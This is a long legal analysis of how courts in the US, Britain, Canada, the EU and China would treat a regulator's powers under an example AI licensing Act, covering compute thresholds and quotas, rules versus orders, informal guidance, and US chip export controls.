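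Under the major questions doctrine a judge decides whether Congress gave the regulator a power, and under the intelligible principle test whether Congress was allowed to give it. The two are easy to confuse because both protect Congress's role as lawmaker and get stricter as the power gets larger, but an order can pass one and fail the other. If section 4 included the sentence about protecting the public, Order 5 would probably survive the intelligible principle test, but a judge could still doubt that "vary" covers a shutdown. If Congress instead wrote that the regulator "may set any quota at zero whenever it chooses", the meaning would be clear, but the clause would give the regulator no guidance and could fail the intelligible principle test.

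### How the justices divided over tariffs

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows that the justices still disagree about the doctrine. A 1977 emergency powers law lets the President "regulate" the importation of foreign property to deal with a foreign threat. President Trump relied on it in 2025 to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. He changed the rates repeatedly, raising one duty on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and to 125 per cent the next day. On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the law did not authorise tariffs.

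| Justices | Did the law authorise the tariffs? | The major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applied, and the President had no clear authority |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not defeat a foreign affairs power like this one |

Only three justices relied on the doctrine, so that part of Roberts's opinion is not a majority ruling. Six justices joined the part that interprets the statute in the ordinary way. Congress had listed nine verbs, none of which referred to taxes or duties, and the government could not name another law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

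The government also argued that a President who may ban imports must be able to do something milder, such as tax them. The majority rejected this because a tax differs in kind from a ban. A regulator defending one of the five orders might argue similarly, for example that a power to remove a licence must include a power to suspend it, and would then need to answer the majority's reasoning.

Roberts's section on major questions is still useful to a drafter because he looked at how Congress writes when it means to delegate tariff power. Congress uses the word "duty", requires an investigation and often limits the amount and duration, for example to 15 per cent for 150 days. Roberts also rejected the government's argument that emergency laws should be read generously.

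*West Virginia* remains binding, and none of the six justices in its majority rejected the major questions doctrine in the tariff case, but they disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a safeguard for Congress's lawmaking power. By his account, Barrett regards it as little more than routine interpretation, in which a sensible reader expects Congress to speak clearly about something so important. On Barrett's approach, a judge could find that clarity in the context of an AI licensing Act, whereas Gorsuch might want it in section 4 itself.

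An AI regulator might also rely on the dissent. If it could present a compute order as a response to a foreign military threat, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might decline to apply the doctrine. Kagan and her colleagues have usually read broad regulatory powers generously, as Gorsuch reminded them. Roberts's answer to the foreign affairs argument rested partly on Congress's exclusive power over tariffs in peacetime. But most of the firms bound by the example Act would be training models in the United States, and a licence to do that is hard to describe as foreign policy.

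### Who decides what "vary" means

Until 2024, an American regulator would have had a good chance of getting a court to accept its reading of "vary". Under the *Chevron* rule, from a 1984 case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The government won the dispute over "small" electric motors under that rule.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's experience, and if Congress has left a choice to the agency, they must respect that choice as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress set.

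Under section 4, a court therefore decides how far "vary" reaches, and the regulator picks the figure within those limits. If "vary" allows a threshold to double or halve, a judge should not replace the regulator's choice of 2 x 10^26 with 1.5 x 10^26. But the regulator can no longer argue that a court must accept a tenfold change because it rests on a reasonable reading of an unclear word. The telephone case is now more useful to challengers, because the FCC lost it even though it could ask for deference.

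### A tenfold rise

Order 1 raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, which would plainly be unlawful without section 4. The Clean Air Act required permits for sites emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, and the EPA tried to use 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases to avoid covering huge numbers of small buildings. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rewrite a number in a statute because it produces awkward results. Section 4 gives the AI regulator the permission that the EPA lacked, so the argument would be about the size of the change.

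The ratio between old and new thresholds is a poor measure of change for compute, although a judge relying on a dictionary could reasonably say that a 900 per cent increase is not moderate. Proposed AI thresholds differ by factors of ten or more, and the largest training runs have been growing about tenfold every 20 months. Scalia's approach of looking at what the change did to the scheme works better here. The licence matters most in this Act because the conditions and quotas depend on it. If Order 1 freed three of the twelve licensed firms from licensing, the scheme would go on much as before. If it freed all but one, the regulator would have done almost exactly what the FCC did.

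The regulator would also argue that Order 1 merely keeps the Act aimed at the firms it originally covered. The FCC failed with a similar argument about a market that had changed since 1934. The AI regulator's argument is stronger because the 1934 Act imposed a flat duty to file, while the example Act contains a number that Congress expected somebody to change. A court would probably accept a tenfold rise two years after the Act passed, but in the first month the same rise would look like a repeal by officials who disagreed with Congress about where the number should start.

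### A tenfold cut

Order 2 lowers the threshold to 10^25, and the protest case is the obvious precedent against it. In both, an official uses a delegated power to lower a legal threshold, so that the law restricts people whom the legislature had chosen to leave alone. If training without a licence is a crime, a British judge could adopt much of Underhill's reasoning.

The Home Secretary could only make provision about the meaning of a word, and a minister had assured Parliament that the regulations would clarify the threshold and not change it. By contrast, section 4 expressly gives a power to change thresholds. Judges also give more weight to freedom to protest than to freedom to train large models. A British court would therefore find it difficult to hold that "vary any threshold" never allows a reduction, but it might well hold that a reduction must leave the law covering roughly the same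 kind of model.

That would make timing important again. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed to match a given model every nine months, it will take about two and a half years for a model trained with 10^25 operations to match one trained with 10^26 when the Act passed. The regulator could then argue that it had lowered the threshold to keep the policy the same. It would need evidence that the newly covered models are as capable as those the Act originally covered.

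In the United States, a developer challenging the order would also invoke the major questions doctrine, but the argument would be weak. The Act is new and specific to AI, so the regulator is not claiming a surprising power under an old law. The number of organisations the order affects would matter. A threshold that brought in two more large companies would look like an adjustment, but requiring hundreds of university laboratories and small firms to apply for licences might not.

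### A quota of zero

The regulator would say that Order 5 only replaces one number with another, for six months, and leaves every licence in place.

A zero quota is difficult to defend, as in Canada, because a licensing Act assumes some licensed activity. In Scalia's terms, a regulator that sets one has changed the heart of the scheme for every licensee. A quota of one operation would do the same, which suggests that a court should look at a quota's practical effect rather than whether it is exactly zero.

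The verb "vary" is also a problem. Licensing statutes often let a regulator "vary, suspend or revoke" a licence, and a lawyer would ask why section 4 leaves out "suspend". The British legal aid Act uses "vary or omit", which suggests that varying something does not include removing it. The regulator might reply that those lists are about licences or services, and that people don't speak of revoking a number.

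Order 5 is also the only order that clearly raises a major question. It would stop the largest training runs in a leading industry, at enormous cost, and companies would say that Congress would never have approved this with one word. Given what Roberts wrote about emergency laws, the regulator could not rely on an emergency alone. It would have a better argument if the Act's text mentioned emergencies and temporary halts.

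American and British judges would therefore probably quash Order 5 under section 4 as written. A temporary cut of half or even three-quarters would be easier to defend, because every licensee could still train a model of the size the Act was meant to permit.

### Whether express words would settle the matter

Congress and Parliament can remove most of these doubts by defining the power in more detail. After the FCC lost, Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which gave the agency the power that the word "modify" had not. The Act told the FCC to stop applying a requirement if it found that the requirement was not needed to keep charges fair or to protect consumers, and that dropping it served the public interest. The FCC then ended price filing for long-distance companies.

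Someone drafting an AI statute could do the same by letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold by up to ten times and set quotas at zero for up to six months. The wording would then cover orders 1, 2 and 5. A British court would have little doubt about the power's scope and so no reason to read it restrictively. An American court would have the clear authority it looks for on a major question.

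General words would be a worse choice than naming a particular power, such as the six-month halt. If the Act let the regulator vary any figure "by any amount and for any reason", a British judge might still ask what changes Parliament had contemplated, and an American company would cite the clause as proof that Congress had given no guidance. Naming the power avoids both problems, provided that the Act also includes a reason for using it.

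Precise wording settles only whether the power covers an order. A clearly authorised shutdown could still fail in the EU or Germany because essential choices are reserved to the legislature, and in Britain on human rights grounds. Regulators everywhere also have to show that they used their power sensibly.

### Licensing without a licensing Act

Governments can also influence the release of AI models without licences or powers to vary them. In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the AI developer Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order led to what the administration calls a "voluntary framework" for developers of frontier models. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted on 13 October that it was still unpublished. Outsiders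 do not know which models it covers.

The administration's order provides that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. On the administration's account, companies talk to the government about new models voluntarily and remain free to release them.

Critics think events have shown otherwise. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sets out the sequence. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration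 had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that the steps together let the President decide when a company may release a model, without a statute or public criteria. He worries that officials could favour a friendly company or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics.

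The critics' inference from the Anthropic case to OpenAI's decision is plausible but hard to prove, since a company might also delay a risky model because the government had shown it a real danger. Their reading of the disclaimer is better supported. The clause limits what officials may do under one section of the order but does not prevent them from using other laws, such as export controls, to produce a similar result.

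A company that wanted to challenge this in court would find each part difficult for a different reason:

- **The export controls** are binding, so there is a decision to challenge. But Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials had gone clearly beyond the statute. It might invoke the major questions doctrine, though Roberts left open how far that applies to foreign affairs powers other than tariffs.
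- **The request to OpenAI** imposed no legal duty, and the company agreed to it. A court would want evidence of a threat. If officials had used one to suppress speech, the company could cite *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that regulators may not coerce private firms to punish or suppress views they dislike.
- **The framework** is secret, so an outsider cannot show what it requires. Somebody could request it under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the government refused, but the government could claim an exemption for national security.

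If the administration announced that nobody could release a frontier model without its approval, the legal position would be much simpler than it is with an informal request. The requirement would need a statute, and a judge could compare it with the statute's words, as in the cases about telephones and tariffs. The *Chadha*-style objection that Congress had been bypassed would also be obvious. An informal request gives a judge no statutory wording to interpret. Conner therefore wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

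India briefly tried a more explicit version. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It cited existing rules that platforms must follow to keep their legal protection for users' content. After founders and investors protested, the minister responsible said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. He also presented permission as a kind of insurance for companies against consumer lawsuits.

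Critics answered that the rules did not require permission for an AI model, and that an advisory could not add such a requirement. An Indian High Court could have examined that objection, because it can set aside official action that has no basis in law. It did not have to, because on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the demand for permission and kept a duty to label unreliable models. The ministry had sent the first advisory to platforms without publishing it, but journalists obtained copies and the minister discussed it in public, so critics could dispute its terms within days. Outsiders still could not dispute the terms of the American framework two months after the administration reportedly finished it.

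## Regulation, individual order or informal guidance: the form of the change

An order can fall within the wording of a power and still be void because the regulator made it in the wrong form. The phrase "by order" in section 4 of the example Act does not settle which form the regulator must use, and a regulator short of time might just post its expectations on a website. The form determines whom the regulator must consult, whom the change binds and how a company can challenge it. The rules in the United States are roughly as follows.

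| Form | Whom the agency must consult | Whom it binds | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The public, usually in a comment period | Everyone in the class it covers | A firm it harms can sue, often before the agency enforces it |
| Individual order | The firm concerned | That firm | The firm asks a court to review the agency's reasons and evidence |
| Guidance | Usually nobody | Nobody, in law | Often it can't, because nothing binding has happened yet |

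### Rules and orders in American law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) divides binding agency action into rulemaking and adjudication. Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code requires an agency making a rule to publish a proposal, take written comments, explain the final version and normally wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. Adjudication ends in an order. Some statutes require a trial-like hearing first, but otherwise the agency can often decide on paper and give brief reasons.

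Under the APA, licensing is a form of adjudication and includes limiting, modifying and attaching conditions to a licence. Order 3, which cuts one licensee's quota, fits that description. Orders 1, 2 and 5 look like rules because they change the law for a whole class of developers.

The APA also defines an "order" as the result of any process except rulemaking. A company challenging Order 2 could argue that Congress used the word in this technical sense, so section 4 lets the regulator adjust one licence at a time but not change the threshold for everyone. The regulator would answer that Congress often uses the word loosely. The statute in the telephone case, for example, let the FCC modify requirements "either in particular instances or by general order". The company could reply that Congress included "general" in that statute but not in section 4. A drafter can avoid this argument by writing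 "by rule or by order".

If a statute lets an agency act by either regulation or individual order, the agency mostly chooses between them. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), known as *Chenery II*. Managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. No rule forbade the purchases, and the SEC did not accuse the managers of fraud. It still refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could, and limited them to what they had paid plus interest. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected this decision because the SEC had relied on judge-made principles that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result from the statute and its own experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947 by five votes to two.

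Justice Murphy wrote that the choice between a general rule and case-by-case decisions lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency", because an agency may not foresee a problem, may know too little to write a rule about it, or may find that the cases vary too much for a general rule. He added that an agency may apply a new standard to past conduct if the unfairness of doing so matters less than the damage to the statute's purpose from not doing so. Justice Jackson, dissenting, objected that the managers had lost the value of their shares although no law or rule had forbidden them to buy the shares.

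*NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969) sets a limit on making rules through individual orders. Three years earlier the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections, had decided a case by announcing that employers must hand over the names and addresses of everyone entitled to vote, but it applied this requirement only to later elections. When the Wyman-Gordon company refused to supply a list, the Board ordered it to. Justice Fortas, writing for four justices, concluded that the Board could not avoid section 553 by making a rule during an adjudication, and two dissenters agreed. But Fortas also thought that the Board's order to Wyman-Gordon was valid by itself, and seven justices voted to enforce it.

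Suppose the AI regulator cuts one firm's quota after an accident and adds, in its reasons, that from January every licensee with a similar record will lose four-fifths of its quota. On Fortas's view, the announcement binds nobody else. The regulator can still cut another firm's quota, but it must open a case against that firm and justify the cut on that firm's own facts.

### A quota regulation that set no quotas

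*Chenery II* helps an agency only if the legislature let it choose between regulation and individual order. In *Brant Dairy v. Milk Commission of Ontario* (1973), a milk board had power to fix and allot quotas by regulation. It made a regulation that repeated the words of the power and left the quotas to its own discretion. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the board had not exercised the power it was given.

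The Federal Court of Appeal set out Justice Laskin's reasoning in *Butler Metal Products Company Limited v. Canada Employment and Immigration Commission* (1982) and applied it to a different scheme. In his view, a body empowered to do something by regulation exceeds its authority if it just repeats the power in a regulation. This turns a power to legislate into a power to administer, and the body in effect delegates to itself in a form the legislature did not authorise. The board, he wrote, "has purported to give itself random power to administer as it sees fit". He relied on a 1956 case in which the federal cabinet, told to make immigration regulations on listed matters, had made one that left those matters to the opinion of inquiry officers.

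The objection matters even though the same board would have chosen the quotas whichever form it used, as the facts of *Butler Metal* show. The company had received a reduction in its unemployment insurance premiums every year from 1973 to 1977. In March 1977 the commission posted it a renewal form, and in August told it that it had missed the deadline. The regulation let employers apply "at such time as the Commission may direct", and the commission had set the time, 60 days from posting, in an internal rule that it never published. The rule also allowed extensions for "special reasons", but nobody told this to the company, which had changed its financial controller twice and thought it might have mislaid the letters.

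The court set the decision aside as unfair. It also held the regulation invalid, partly because the commission had left itself to decide the timing, as the milk board had done with quotas. Justice Heald pointed out that a regulation must be registered and published, so the people it affects can find it. An AI developer planning a training run that will take months needs to know its quota as much as an employer needs to know a deadline.

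Canadian courts have also applied the principle to cities. In *Canadian Institute of Public Real Estate Co.'s v. City of Toronto*, the city had statutory power to require or prohibit certain facilities on developed land. Its by-law requiring them repeated the statute almost word for word, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down.

It is harder to say how much a regulation must decide. Keyes, in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law*, describes an emerging duty to use legislative power to define rights and obligations, not to hand out discretion. In one of his examples, a by-law closed service stations at night unless they had a permit. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the city clerk could give a limited number of permits in rotation to the stations on a list, but rejected a clause that let the clerk drop a station from the list on evidence "satisfactory to the city clerk".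 Keyes worries, though, that judges without clear guidelines will interfere too much, and he thinks regulators should often choose how much detail to include.

The legislature can avoid the problem with express words. According to the Nova Scotia Courts, the province's Dairy Industry Act lets a marketing council make quota regulations, and a separate section lets the council delegate that power, including the making of regulations, to the dairy board. The law firm Harper Grey reports that a judge upheld the resulting quota regulation because the Act allowed the delegation.

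If section 4 read "by regulation" instead of "by order", the regulator could not make a regulation setting each licensee's quota at whatever the regulator thinks appropriate. Order 3 would also be void if the regulator simply wrote to the firm. But a regulation could provide that any licensee with two serious incidents in a year loses four-fifths of its quota, and the regulator could apply it to the firm the next day. Such a regulation would take longer to prepare, but the firm's competitors would know the rule that applied to them.

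### Guidance that firms have to obey

Regulators use guidance to tell firms how they read the law or mean to use their discretion. Under section 553 an American agency can issue guidance without taking public comments, because in theory it changes nobody's legal position. Regulators value the speed, and sometimes later treat the guidance as binding.

In the early 1990s, the Ontario Securities Commission was unhappy with the way some dealers sold penny stocks, very cheap shares that are easy to manipulate, but it had no general power to make rules. It issued a policy statement describing in detail how dealers should sell them, with set forms and exemptions, and warned that it might use its power to act in the public interest against dealers who did not comply. Ainsley Financial and other dealers sued. An Ontario court declared the statement illegal in August 1993, and the Court of Appeal agreed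 in *Ainsley Financial Corporation v. Ontario Securities Commission* (1994). The appeal judges held that a regulator needs no special authority to publish guidelines but can't use them to impose requirements backed by the threat of a penalty.

Bilodeau, who studied the consequences for Quebec, wrote that the ruling had the effect of a bomb because it damaged an important part of how the commission operated. The Ontario legislature then gave the commission a proper rule-making power.

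American judges have reached similar results. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside guidance on monitoring conditions in air pollution permits because EPA officials treated it as binding when they reviewed permits. The document carried a disclaimer that it was only guidance, which the judges dismissed as boilerplate.

Guidance is especially powerful in a licensing scheme because every firm needs the regulator's agreement before it can act. Suppose the regulator dropped Order 4 and announced in a note that it "expects" applicants to hold a certificate from a named evaluator. The note would be lawful if the regulator judged each application on its merits and sometimes licensed a firm without a certificate, but if it refused every such firm, a court that followed *Ainsley* would treat the note as a rule made without authority.

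### Which documents may create a licence in China

China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, lists the instruments that may create a licence. The national legislature can create one by law. If there is no such law, the State Council, the central government's cabinet, can do so by administrative regulation or, when necessary, by decision. Local legislatures and provincial governments have narrower powers, and a licence that a provincial government creates lasts a year at most. Ministries cannot create licences, but they may issue rules on how to run an existing one, provided those rules do not add conditions that conflict with the higher law.

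In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. These are ministry-level rules, so they could not create a licence, and they leave any licensing requirement to laws and administrative regulations. The measures require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people. Although a filing formally only notifies the authorities, officials test a model before they accept the filing, and firms generally wait for acceptance before they open the service to the public.

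A company that could not get its filing accepted could argue that the duty is a disguised licence. This is much the same complaint as in *Ainsley*, except that in China a statute forbids disguised licensing. The argument is reasonable on the text, but a firm that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next model has little reason to make it in court. If China's legislature passed the example Act, sections 1 and 4 would be safe from this objection. A ministry that imposed Order 4 by its own rule, relying only on section 2, would have to show that the certificate only filled in a condition the law already contained.

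### A quota on chips

The United States imposed the main real quota on an input to AI, and did so by rule. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, or the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the framework to Allied rationing in the First World War.

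BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national cap.

The caps used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which reflects how fast a chip can calculate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a conversion that works out at about 16,000 TPP for one Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers use for training. The main limits were these:

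- Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.
- Any one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).
- Large American and allied cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.
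- A company based in the middle group could apply for a separate status that allowed it more than six times its whole country's cap.

A country that installed its full allocation and ran it at top speed for a year could perform about 1.6 x 10^27 operations, less than a third of one licensee's annual quota in the example Act. Companies without special status had to compete for their country's allocation, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned clients that the rule had started a race between them.

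BIS could set these quotas without proposing them first because the exemption that makes export controls so hard to challenge also covers section 553's notice-and-comment requirements. It issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and the public could comment until mid-May. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) received 67 comments, according to its docket.

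The quotas never applied in practice. In May 2025, just before the compliance date, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). It promised to formalise this with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The notice took 18 months, and until then the caps remained formally in force while exporters relied on an announcement that BIS could have withdrawn.

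On the same occasion, BIS published related guidance. In one document it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules. In another it said that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies would raise a red flag. Neither document was issued as a rule, but a bank or cloud company will usually act as if it had been.

### Licences one at a time

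The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the national quotas with individual decisions. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then changed the policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

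That rule contains its own quota. According to the text in the Federal Register, an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to customers in the United States. If American sales double, the limit doubles without any official having to vary it. A compute quota tied to the size of the largest training runs would work the same way, except that the licensed firms' own behaviour would move their limit.

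*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. If the chips were all about as fast as an H200, the approvals came to more than 17 times the three-year cap for a middle-group country under the abandoned rule.

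The public learned the total only on 19 November, when the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. US law keeps export licences confidential, with an exception for Congress. A rule allowing 880,000 chips into China would have appeared in the Federal Register with reasons, and members of Congress could have debated it in January. Individual licences allowed the same exports one buyer at a time. *Chenery II* concerned a single group of managers, and Murphy's confidence in case-by-case decisions is harder to share when the cases are secret and add up to national policy.

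Three days before those records came out, BIS had gone back to making a general rule. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres elsewhere, especially in South-East Asia. Under the interim final rule of 16 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, Macau or an embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets BIS add further countries. The rule also formally rescinds the 2025 caps. BIS will again take comments after the rule takes effect, for 60 days. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Katten's *Commerce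 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The new rule also reverses earlier guidance, in which BIS advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. BIS apparently thought it needed the legislation, and a company challenging the rule would cite both the guidance and the support for the bill.

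BIS now maintains that renting this capacity to Chinese companies has been unlawful since an October 2023 rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). American agencies generally can't make retroactive rules unless Congress clearly lets them. An interpretation avoids that limit because, in theory, it only explains what the law meant all along. But a company facing a penalty for rentals in 2024 could argue that it had no fair warning and cite the agency's own guidance as evidence.

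### The form each order needs

Section 553 would apply to an American AI regulator, because licensing companies to train models in the United States is not an export control. Unlike BIS, the regulator could not routinely bring in new quotas before taking comments.

| Order | Form in US law | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the threshold | Rule | Comments first, but it can take effect at once because it lifts a restriction |
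| 2. Lower the threshold | Rule | Comments first, then normally 30 days' notice |
| 3. Cut one firm's quota | Individual order | Reasons and evidence about that firm |
| 4. Require a certificate | Rule, or a condition in each licence | Guidance cannot make it compulsory |
| 5. Set all quotas at zero | Rule | Comments first, unless the regulator has good cause to skip them |

EU law draws a similar distinction between individual decisions and general acts, but with different consequences. A firm that receives a decision addressed to it has two months to challenge it in the EU courts. A firm challenging a general delegated act has the same two months, but must also show that the act affects it directly and needs no further implementing measures. A developer that only expects to cross a new threshold next year might well fail that test.

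Orders 3 and 5 both change the quota in section 3, but the regulator would have to justify them differently. Order 3 depends on facts about one firm, such as an accident or a false report. The firm knows those facts best, so the regulator has to let it answer them, subject to whatever hearing its licence entitles it to. Order 5 depends on facts about the whole industry, so no licensee has a special claim to be heard, and each gets the same chance to comment as a university or a campaign group.

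Canadian judges drew this distinction in a dispute over milk quotas. Ontario's dairy board had introduced a new quota policy without giving farmers advance notice, and a tribunal held that this was unfair. Mann reported for a farming magazine that the judges disagreed, describing the decision as "of a legislative nature", so the rules of procedural fairness did not apply. Farmers who dislike a general policy therefore have to take it up with politicians.

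A regulator with twelve licensees could try to avoid the comment period for Order 5 by sending twelve letters, each cutting one quota to zero. *Chenery II* gives it some freedom to act by individual order. But twelve identical letters with no finding about any particular firm amount to a rule, and a judge could treat them as one. The regulator would do better to use the APA's exception for cases where comments are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Judges read that exception narrowly, though a serious accident the day before would be a strong case for it. A statute can also set its own procedure, as the FRONTIER Act bill does for emergency orders.

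Conversely, the regulator could disguise Order 3 as a general rule, for instance by cutting the quota of "every licensee that used more than 4 x 10^27 operations for training last year" when only one did. The firm would argue that the regulator had aimed the rule at it and owed it an individual decision. The argument is stronger if the regulator chose the cut-off after looking at the figures.

In an industry with very few firms, an order to one company can have nearly the same effect as a general rule. Export law lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company by informing it, and the November rule repeats that power. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion as a result. The notice bound only Nvidia, but no other company made the H20, so Chinese buyers lost access to the chip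 as completely as they would have under a general rule.

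## Changing the terms for a firm that already holds a licence

Order 3 cuts one firm's yearly training quota from 5 x 10^27 operations to 10^27. Suppose that section 4 of the example Act is valid, that "vary" covers the cut, and that the regulator was right to make it by individual order. The firm can still complain that it bought chips and started training in reliance on the old quota. Most legal systems protect licence holders against sudden changes, mainly by controlling how and when a regulator changes the terms. Few give the holder a right to keep the old terms.

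### Notice and a chance to answer

Before a US agency opens a case to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, section 558(c) of the APA requires it to give the holder written notice of the facts behind the action and a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance", according to FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 558*. The agency may skip both steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

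A quota cut does not obviously fall under this rule. The APA's definition of licensing also covers limiting and modifying, and the regulator would argue that Congress left those verbs out of section 558(c) on purpose. The firm could reasonably reply that the APA defines a licence as the whole "or a part" of a permission, so cutting a quota by four-fifths withdraws part of the permission. Even if the firm wins that argument, a regulator that cuts a quota after an accident can usually invoke public safety.

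Constitutional due process fills some of the gap. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended an uninsured clergyman's driving licence after a child cycled into his car, and refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that the state could not take away a licence he needed for his work without a hearing on that point. An AI developer could make the same argument. Outside an emergency, it should at least be able to see and answer the evidence before the cut takes effect.

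Congress wrote a fuller procedure for radio and television stations. Section 316 of the Communications Act, as reproduced on govinfo (the US government's online library), lets the FCC modify a station's licence if it judges that this will promote "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC must give the holder written reasons and at least 30 days to protest. According to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), the FCC can shorten that period where life or property is at risk and generally has the burden of proof at any hearing, and other stations can protest if they think the change would modify their own licences.

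The licence holder does not have to agree to a change. In *Peoples Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1953), a case about the FCC's national plan for television channels, the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could modify a licence although nobody had applied for a modification. The power has a limit, much like the one in the telephone case about the verb "modify". In 2000 the D.C. Circuit let the FCC make broadcasters give up their analogue channels and move to digital, because they would still be running television stations afterwards.

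Britain has moved away from consent too. Until November 2011, the energy regulator, now Ofgem, needed the holder's consent to change an individual licence under section 11 of the *Electricity Act 1989*. If the holder refused, the regulator had to take the dispute to the competition authority. Under the current Act, Ofgem can change the conditions without consent. It must publish the proposed change, its effect and the reasons for it, and allow at least 28 days for comments. After it publishes a decision, it must normally wait another 56 days before the change takes effect. Licence holders therefore normally have at least 84 days' warning, and they now have a right of appeal instead of a veto.

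### Reasons and the cost of the change

Nuclear operators have stronger protection against new demands. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the word "backfitting" for a change to an existing reactor, or to the procedures for running it, that results from a new rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. According to eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC may require such a change only if a documented analysis shows two things:

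1. The change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security.
2. That increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the facility concerned.

The analysis must consider, among other things, the cost of shutting the plant down during the work and whether the change suits a plant of that age and design.

The NRC can avoid this test when it enforces an existing rule or commitment, when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when it redefines how much protection is adequate. Under NRC guidelines from 1990, costs do not count in any of these cases. The exceptions stem partly from a 1987 D.C. Circuit decision, which struck down an earlier version of the rule because it left room for the NRC to weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The nuclear statute does not allow that.

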